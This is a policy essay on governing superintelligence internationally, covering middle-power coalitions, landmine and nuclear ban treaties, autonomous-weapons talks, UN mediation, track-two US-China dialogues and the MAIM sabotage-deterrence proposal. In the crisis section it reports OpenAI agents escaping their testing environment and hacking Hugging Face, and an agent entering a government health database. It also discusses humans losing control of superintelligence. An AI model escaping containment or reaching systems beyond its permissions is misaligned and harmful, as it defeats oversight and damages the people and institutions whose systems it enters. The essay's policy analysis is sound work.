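Finally, the founders can set terms for latecomers, such as seats on a governing board, time to adapt, or a minimum-participation clause. But a state that can join later on equally good terms has no reason to hurry, and a state that knows the others badly want it to join can ask for changes. For example, in 1994 supporters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rewrote its rules on deep-sea mining to meet American objections, but the United States still has not joined.

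### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Most supporters of this view want to persuade the great powers, but *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes stopping them. It first argues that the alternatives are bad. Middle powers cannot compete seriously in the race to superintelligence, and none of them can talk a superpower out of it alone. The only other option is what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with one superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty after that superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The superpower would also have to keep control of its own AI, and its allies would have almost no influence over whether it did.

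One proposal is a treaty whose members would together deter any state from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research are unacceptable and what penalty follows each breach, from tighter export controls through sanctions to complete economic isolation. They would all act at once, so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. In an extreme case, they could treat dangerous AI development like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

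In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the paper with being honest about what such a coalition would need, including threats to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. But Leicht thinks no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarised at home and standing up to foreigners over it would be too easy a political win.

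The plan depends on members being able to hurt the United States more than it can hurt them. At present the opposite seems true. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match such sums. Middle powers do not have to match American spending to obstruct it, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Stronger evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models and Anthropic took both offline to comply. The order took effect at once and affected America's allies along with everyone else, while an embargo on chip-making machines would take years to have a serious effect.

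Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that when leaders discussed the order at the G7 summit in Évian, French President Macron called it "strictly nationalist", asked Trump to share the models, and promised more money for France's own AI industry. France is a middle power that lost access to the models, but none of its reaction resembles the response that Amadori and colleagues need.

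The United States could retaliate in areas other than AI. Eleven of the 20 countries that launched the September appeal belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence, and several border Russia. Acting together spreads the damage only if every country stays in, and a superpower can offer members incentives to leave. According to Chatham House, these could include guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs in exchange for full commitment to the superpower's technology. A government would have to turn that down to guard against a danger that may never arrive, while the losses from American sanctions would be certain and immediate.

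Amadori and colleagues reasonably answer that if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone or end the independence of every other country, no trade sanction is worse. A government that believed this should accept the risk of sanctions. But evidence strong enough to convince twenty cautious governments would probably convince many people in Washington and Beijing too, so the coalition would be easiest to form when it was least necessary. The exception is when the leading power is confident it can control its AI and everyone else fears that power rather than the AI itself.

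Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* suggests that middle powers ask for a pause and, if the United States refuses, ask it instead to build a superintelligence that will not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow much richer than everyone else, so it would give up less than it would by pausing. Other countries would need some way to check that the system was built as promised.

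### The Mine Ban Treaty

Supporters of acting without the great powers often point to landmines. In 1996 states tried to restrict anti-personnel mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, and got only weak rules. Canada then invited any government that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately, and those governments finished a treaty in little more than a year. The 1997 treaty bans members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines, and it came into force in 1999.

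More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas did not. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Of the more than 50 countries that once produced mines, only about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

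Some states outside the treaty changed their behavior as well. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly disappeared. The United States has used almost none since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Treaty members may not help anyone else use mines, so using them complicates joint operations with allies who have joined. The treaty did not cause all of these changes, though. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the public campaign against them may have mattered more than the law.

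American restraint also proved easy to reverse. Trump dropped Obama's limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, Biden agreed to supply the mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. Russia has laid huge numbers of these mines in Ukraine since 2022.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and they had left by February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over. About 160 states remain, but the five that left had the most obvious military use for mines. Three of them, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, signed the appeal for control of frontier AI a year later.

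The landmine example is less encouraging for AI than it first looks. Armies that did not expect an invasion gave up fairly little by giving up landmines. Each new member also helped by itself, because fewer mines in a country meant fewer injuries there, whatever the United States did. Norway joining an AI treaty, by contrast, would not reduce the number of frontier models in the world.

### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

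Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because a few states have them and most do not. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies boycotted the negotiations. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the treaty. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

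By September 2025, 74 states had joined and another 25 had signed but not ratified, together just over half of the world's countries. Members include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet warheads, and South Africa, which built its own and then dismantled them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

The treaty has not reduced anyone's arsenal. China's grew from roughly 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The treaty's effects have been more modest. Members are obliged to help victims of nuclear tests and clean up test sites, and some pension funds and banks no longer invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Trump administration wrote to states that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw, which suggests it did not consider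 the treaty completely irrelevant.

The treaty lets a nuclear-armed state destroy its weapons first and then join, or join first and destroy them by a deadline under inspection. An AI treaty might usefully copy the second route by letting the United States or China join before it had met every requirement. So far no nuclear-armed state has used either route, which suggests that convenient terms do little to persuade a state that does not want to join.

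The two treaties provide little evidence about leverage, because their members never tried to use it. Buyers of AI and makers of chip equipment have more to bargain with than most opponents of nuclear weapons did. The treaties do show fairly clearly that a norm the great powers haven't joined can change their behaviour in minor ways, especially when the weapon is not very important to them, but frontier AI is very important to them.

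### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The negotiations on autonomous weapons are now where the landmine talks were in 1996. They began after Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, raised the problem in 2013. They take place under the same convention, which now has 128 parties.

In September 2026 a group of government experts finished a list of elements for a future agreement. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The experts kept the principle that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final text no longer covers the design and development of the weapons, mentions ethics, or includes the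 idea that such systems should be predictable and traceable.

The parties met again from 16 to 21 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, and around 100 countries wanted such rules soon. Campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year.

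Russia did the most to stop them. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States and Israel also opposed a binding commitment. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused the Russians of bad faith but said the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relayed the Guardian's account, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were at least open to one.

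These positions do not divide neatly between middle powers and great powers. Germany and Türkiye had signed the appeal for human control of AI two months earlier, but both are developing weapons with AI and did not want a binding law on such weapons. China's openness may also mean less than it appears, because in earlier rounds China defined the weapons to be banned so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

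The conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument. They may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The experts have to work by consensus, so Russia will still have a veto in 2028.

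Meanwhile, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The idea of negotiating without the consensus rule has therefore returned. Some observers and former military officials say that states should be ready to start a new process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). This is still a suggestion, not a formal proposal from a government offering to host the talks. Supporters could negotiate among themselves, as states did on landmines and on cluster munitions in 2008, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate, as states did on nuclear weapons. They appear to have the votes, since 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument.

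A treaty made in either way could be stronger and agreed sooner than anything Russia would allow in Geneva. Russia, the United States and Israel probably wouldn't join, and Türkiye and South Korea might not either, so the treaty would start without many of the countries that make the weapons. Ukraine, which has already suspended its landmine obligations because of the war, would face a hard choice about joining. Hesitant governments can also use the new mandate as an excuse to put off any decision until 2028.

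## The view that neutral mediators can bring the rivals together

Supporters of mediation want to work directly with the United States and China rather than start without them. A neutral state, envoy or international official would help the two rivals towards terms that neither would accept if the other proposed them.

Supporters of this view think mediators could help mainly because the rivals are suspicious of each other. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Washington already restricts the chips China can buy, which gives them some reason for suspicion. They might find the same proposal easier to consider if it came from a country with no frontier models of its own. Without any power to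 punish, a mediator can make such proposals, carry messages when the two governments have stopped talking, and let each make a concession without appearing to give in to the other.

Thomas Greminger, the Swiss diplomat who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks the rivals would have a motive to respond. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that states with very different world views have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation because they wanted to protect themselves. A shared sense of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Greminger supports a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think-tank in Mumbai. Under the compact, states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond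 together, without heavy regulation. The precedents Greminger cites give reason to expect that rivals can cooperate when they feel threatened, but they don't show that the cooperation depended on a mediator.

### The Secretary-General and the technology envoy

The UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any matter that may threaten international peace to the Security Council. By long custom, the Secretary-General also offers good offices, in person or through an envoy. But the Secretary-General cannot order a state to attend talks or accept terms.

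Jeffrey Feltman, the UN's head of political affairs from 2012 to 2018, told Goldberg in October 2026 that the Secretary-General still has useful tools. The Secretary-General can call meetings, appoint people and speak to the Security Council, which together can make a crisis hard for the world to ignore. Feltman gave the war in Sudan as an example. AI, by contrast, already has leaders' attention. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017.

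Feltman also recalled that the UN's best way into a troubled country was offering to help keep its conflict off the Security Council's agenda. That offer would mean little to the United States or China, because each has a veto there.

The UN also depends on China and the United States for money. They owed about 88% of the $6.34 billion in unpaid dues at the end of April 2026, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). In September China paid its regular dues for the year in full, while the United States paid part of what it owed. A Secretary-General who angers either government risks losing UN funding as well as derailing the talks.

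Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, is the UN's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Gill's office coordinates the UN's work on digital technology and helps governments carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. The job differs from that of the envoys whom the UN sends to wars. Gill can advise governments, organise meetings and make proposals, but has no mandate to mediate between Washington and Beijing. Gill does have experience of difficult talks between them, having chaired the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018.

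### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Two newer UN bodies deal only with AI. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025 with one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. Neither may deal with military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they write a summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, along with shorter briefs when they see a need. These reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments of a growing danger but cannot tell them what to do about it. It also has no right to inspect a model or demand data from a company.

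A scientific panel could help a mediator by giving both rivals independent evidence about the dangers of AI, but both governments would have to trust the panel. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of one such panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against.

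The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The participants discuss cooperation but do not negotiate commitments.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the scientific panel presented a preliminary report there and that Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

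*The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) gives a less flattering account. American and Chinese representatives attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Speakers said relatively little about military uses, mass surveillance or corporate power, partly because these subjects might have split the meeting. Komaitis warns that governments will settle these disputes elsewhere, in small groups with less public accountability. A mediator might be less worried by this, since rivals seldom make concessions in public.

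The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

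### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported three days earlier that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that organisers expected Chinese experts. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report on the day by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither delegation.

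The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. This probably made it easier for great powers to attend, but it also excluded much of what they fear from each other. Guterres nevertheless repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of processors. Guterres wants a global fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

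Poor countries have practical reasons to want this help. Gill said before the summit that high-income countries had 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries had six. Mottley wanted small states to have more control over what they buy. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

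Guterres's main proposal was a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, which he asked states to develop within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves. Governments would also share information about serious incidents. Each country would keep its own system, but WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms so that countries could use each other's results.

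Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. That would be useful to the many countries that buy AI. The "independent and credible oversight" that Guterres wants alongside the framework would be difficult, because outside evaluators would still need permission to examine unreleased models.

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything. It also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan noted that both countries had stayed out of earlier important safety initiatives. Small states got a hearing in Bridgetown, and the proposal produced there was one the rivals could join later. But this was not mediation, because it dealt with national safety systems and access to AI rather than the disputes between the United States and China.

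### Guterres at the Security Council, and the search for a successor

On 24 November, Guterres raised the subject in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks.

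Guterres described three dangers to peace. The first is the spread of AI in warfare, where connecting it to the systems that control nuclear weapons could be catastrophic. The second is that AI spreads falsehoods, which makes peace talks harder because the parties cannot agree on what is real. The third is an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He told the Council that it had a special duty to keep this competition from threatening peace, and that the most capable countries had the greatest responsibility.

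Xinhua's report of the speech mentions no offer to mediate. Guterres was using his office to put public pressure on the great powers, which is legitimate but different from carrying private proposals between them. Feltman thinks Guterres has generally been cautious about peace and security because he did not want to worsen relations among those powers.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not chosen his successor. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports the results of a tenth secret straw poll, held on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes to "encourage" her candidacy and four to "discourage" it, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes for and five against,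 including one from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven for and eight against, including three from permanent members. Some diplomats suggested that a senior UN official might have to run the organisation temporarily.

All seven candidates in the race in October had made mediation and conflict prevention a priority, according to Goldberg. Nusseibeh has since promised to make ending the war in Sudan her top priority in her first 100 days. Guterres said in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* that he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI. But the selection process favours candidates who have not upset any great power. A candidate who promised to press Washington and Beijing hard on AI would have trouble getting past their vetoes.

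### States that offer a place to meet

In May 2024, Switzerland hosted closed-door talks on AI between American and Chinese envoys in Geneva. PBS reported that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The two sides had not prepared properly and arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The neutral venue did not prevent this. A more active mediator might have prevented it by settling the agenda with each side beforehand, but Hass wants the two governments to do that work themselves.

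Other hosts have brought together people outside government. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand. In July 2026, the Holy See hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, and the assembly issued a "Rome Declaration" on disarming AI. Greminger takes it as one sign that opinion is converging on the need to contain extreme risks. Nobel laureates can add prestige to an idea but have no power to commit governments to it.

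### How track-two dialogues work

Much of the contact between American and Chinese experts takes place in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Usually a think-tank or university on each side chooses the participants, who meet privately, often for several years. They speak for themselves, so they can discuss ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer. They can then pass the more promising ideas to their own governments, which may adopt them, ignore them or deny any connection with them.

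Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs another on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, was off the record, but the committee published the resulting *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Samm Sacks, who took part in several other dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus.

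The best-documented case of an idea passing from these meetings to governments is about military talks, not AI. In 2022 China cut off direct talks between the Chinese and US militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans used track-two meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in November 2023. Beran's account is better evidence than a participant's belief that officials were listening, because she served in the government that used the channel.

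Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in dialogues on military AI, says that only years of quiet track-two discussion made it possible for Biden and Xi to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The discussions probably helped, but it is hard to verify that they were necessary, because the meetings are private and governments can deny that they had any influence. According to Tech Policy Press, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue also helped prepare the official Geneva meeting in 2024, though the preparation was not enough, given how that meeting went.

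Hass says the dialogue has progressed unevenly, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. Shanahan has noticed that Chinese participants now say AI is too important not to discuss even though China trails in some areas. In 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

Most participants in these dialogues have worked in foreign policy or the military, and few come from AI companies or technical research, as China-US Focus points out. They may understand each other's politics well without knowing whether a proposed safeguard would work. Including more technical experts would create a different risk. IAPS, the think tank where Karson Elmgren works, warns that participants could reveal how to build dangerous systems or how advanced their own country's systems are.

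Track-two talks also need governments that want the results. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with the talks than earlier administrations. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a dialogue on economics, said the talks can gain time and do preparatory work but cannot make up for a lack of political leadership.

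Most of these dialogues have no neutral mediator. American and Chinese institutions run them together, sometimes in each other's capitals. Their record supports the idea that private talks without enforcement power can help, but it provides little evidence about whether a third country needs to be involved.

### Do the rivals want a mediator?

The obvious objection is that the United States and China already talk to each other and have not publicly asked anyone to mediate. In May 2026, a senior American official said that the White House wanted a channel to communicate with Beijing about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held direct talks on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. They also agreed that month to set up the incident channel.

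A mediator could slow such talks down or leak what the two sides say. David Edelman of MIT, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, suspects that international organisations would find it even harder than governments to keep up with AI. Talks between governments at the UN also tend to exclude the companies that build the technology. Edelman expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront of AI governance, because those two countries have the most to gain or lose.

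Defenders of mediation can answer that governments rarely ask for help in public because it can make them look weak. They can add that disputes over other issues can disrupt direct talks, as happened to the military talks in 2022. A third country could keep a channel open when one of the rivals closes its own, as Switzerland did for the United States and Iran.

A mediator might also be able to widen the agenda. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which AI Safety in China interpreted as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of risks. A neutral mediator could privately ask each government what else it would discuss, so that neither would have to make the first offer.

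The reply is a reasonable argument for having a mediator ready, but it is less persuasive on whether the rivals need one now, while they are still talking. The UN would also be a difficult choice for Washington, which voted against the UN's scientific panel. A state that both governments trust, working quietly and only when asked, would have a better chance. Even if talks broke down, there might be no opening for a mediator, since the United States and China restored their military talks after 2022 with help from their own experts.

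## The view that rivalry rules out a dependable agreement

The fourth view is that there is no agreement both rivals would keep, at least if it limits what they may build, so a mediator could not help. Some of its supporters think the leading country would be foolish to bind itself. Others think neither country would believe the other's promise, or that only a disaster could change their minds. A few writers would replace the agreement with a threat to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence.

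### The leader should not bind itself

When reporters asked Donald Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

He made the same argument to the UN General Assembly on 22 September and said the American lead was large. He also renamed AI "superintelligence", or SI, in that speech because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). The administration now uses the word for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than humans. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation",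 though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the Security Council fuller reasons on 23 September. He said that elected representatives should regulate AI for their own people and other countries should do the same for theirs. The United States was already testing new models with the companies that build them and coordinating repairs to security flaws. He therefore saw no reason to pause development or create new international controls, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). This was settled policy, as Kratsios had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of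 AI*, and repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

People who hold this view also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks describes Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He adds that a company frightened by its own unreleased model could slow down without anyone's permission.

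A country can regulate its own companies without a treaty, as Kratsios says, but American law cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model that anyone can download. Whether the United States would lose its lead under an agreement depends on the kind of limit. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up, since both countries would eventually reach the same level. If a rule instead slowed both countries equally, the gap in ability would remain and China would need longer to close it.

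The size of the lead and whether a small lead could become permanent are questions of fact. Whether Americans should accept foreign oversight even if it made them safer is partly a question of values, because some people see losing sovereignty as a harm in itself.

The administration's position is also narrower than its language suggests. It objects to international regulators more than to dealing with China, and three days after Kratsios spoke, Washington and Beijing announced the incident channel. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

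### Neither side would believe the other

When the United States accused Chinese companies on 8 September of extracting data from American models, the FBI and the National Security Agency said that the Chinese government probably knew, according to the Hindustan Times. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised Chinese companies. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese developers had routed users to its Claude model to collect the exchanges as training data. It said that some users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans.

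Chinese officials had their own reasons for suspicion. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, he also called for blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and cracking down on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI. The accusation had some basis, since China would have had to slow down while also losing computing power. Washington does license some chip sales, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA, but Beijing has often asked for looser controls as a condition for talking about AI.

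The Hindustan Times article also describes more practical obstacles. Americans who took part in earlier talks complain that Chinese negotiators repeat prepared statements and that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. Some American officials allege that China sends spies to track-two dialogues. Beijing wants Washington to clarify its goals before formal talks.

None of these accusations shows that either government would break an AI agreement, because no such agreement existed. Their 2015 promise not to hack for trade secrets is a better test. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of this kind afterwards, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The promise seems to have had some effect, but not one that either side could depend on once relations worsened.

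People who agree on how likely each country is to cheat, which is a hard factual question, can still disagree about how much risk to accept, because that depends on their values. Someone who fears Chinese dominance most will want near-certainty of compliance before agreeing to a pause. Someone who is more afraid of losing control of AI may settle for weaker assurances.

### Waiting for a crisis

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told the Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think-tank Chatham House, makes this argument in full. It argues that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods.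 According to the paper, better-designed summits will not change this, but a crisis might, because governments would have to decide quickly, would find it harder to block action, and would see coordination as a way out.

Their precedents include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which led to agreement on international safety norms. Within five months, states had finished two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and tightened international rules on bank capital.

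Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and warn that crises often produce bad rules. According to Chatham House, crises also tend to activate arrangements that already exist, so governments need to prepare. The Financial Stability Board, for example, grew out of a forum the G7 founded in 1999. For AI, the paper recommends treaty drafts that governments could adopt quickly, formal emergency powers for AI security institutes, ways to shut down models, and private channels between governments.

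The precedents are less convincing for rivals than for states in general. According to the paper, the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 strengthened national cyber authorities and clarified norms. But the UN cyber talks deadlocked the following month. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which the paper treats as a cautionary tale, Washington and Beijing blamed each other. An AI disaster that looked like an attack could also lead rivals to blame each other.

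Several alarming incidents also occurred in 2026. In July, the OpenAI agents that escaped their testing environment also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the day Kratsios addressed the Council, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. These incidents may have helped bring about the incident channel, but the United States did not change its position on international control. Supporters of the crisis argument can answer that the incidents were not serious enough, but they could say this after any incident that fails to produce an agreement, which makes the argument hard to test.

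It also assumes that governments will survive the crisis with enough control to negotiate. That is plausible after a financial crash or a bad cyberattack, but much less plausible if humans lose control of a superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. Liao told VOA that experts should work out now how such errors could start or worsen a war.

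### Sabotage in place of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a substitute for agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

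The plan starts from the danger, described by Katzke and Futerman, that a state losing the race to superintelligence has reason to attack before its rival finishes. They argued that this called for mutual restraint, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have states deliberately threaten such an attack.

The losing state could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. If both states expect such attacks to make their projects fail, neither should make an outright bid for superintelligence.

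The main line that neither side may cross is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan by arguing that frontier projects are easy targets. Their data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, most developers have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile.

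A threat of sabotage deters racing only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed, and the required likelihood rises with the value of building superintelligence alone. In the pause-or-race example, with an expected loss of 1, a state gets 4 points by racing alone and 3 if both states pause. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, the state does better by pausing when sabotage has more than a 25% chance of success. If building superintelligence alone were worth 50 points, the chance would have to be above 94%.

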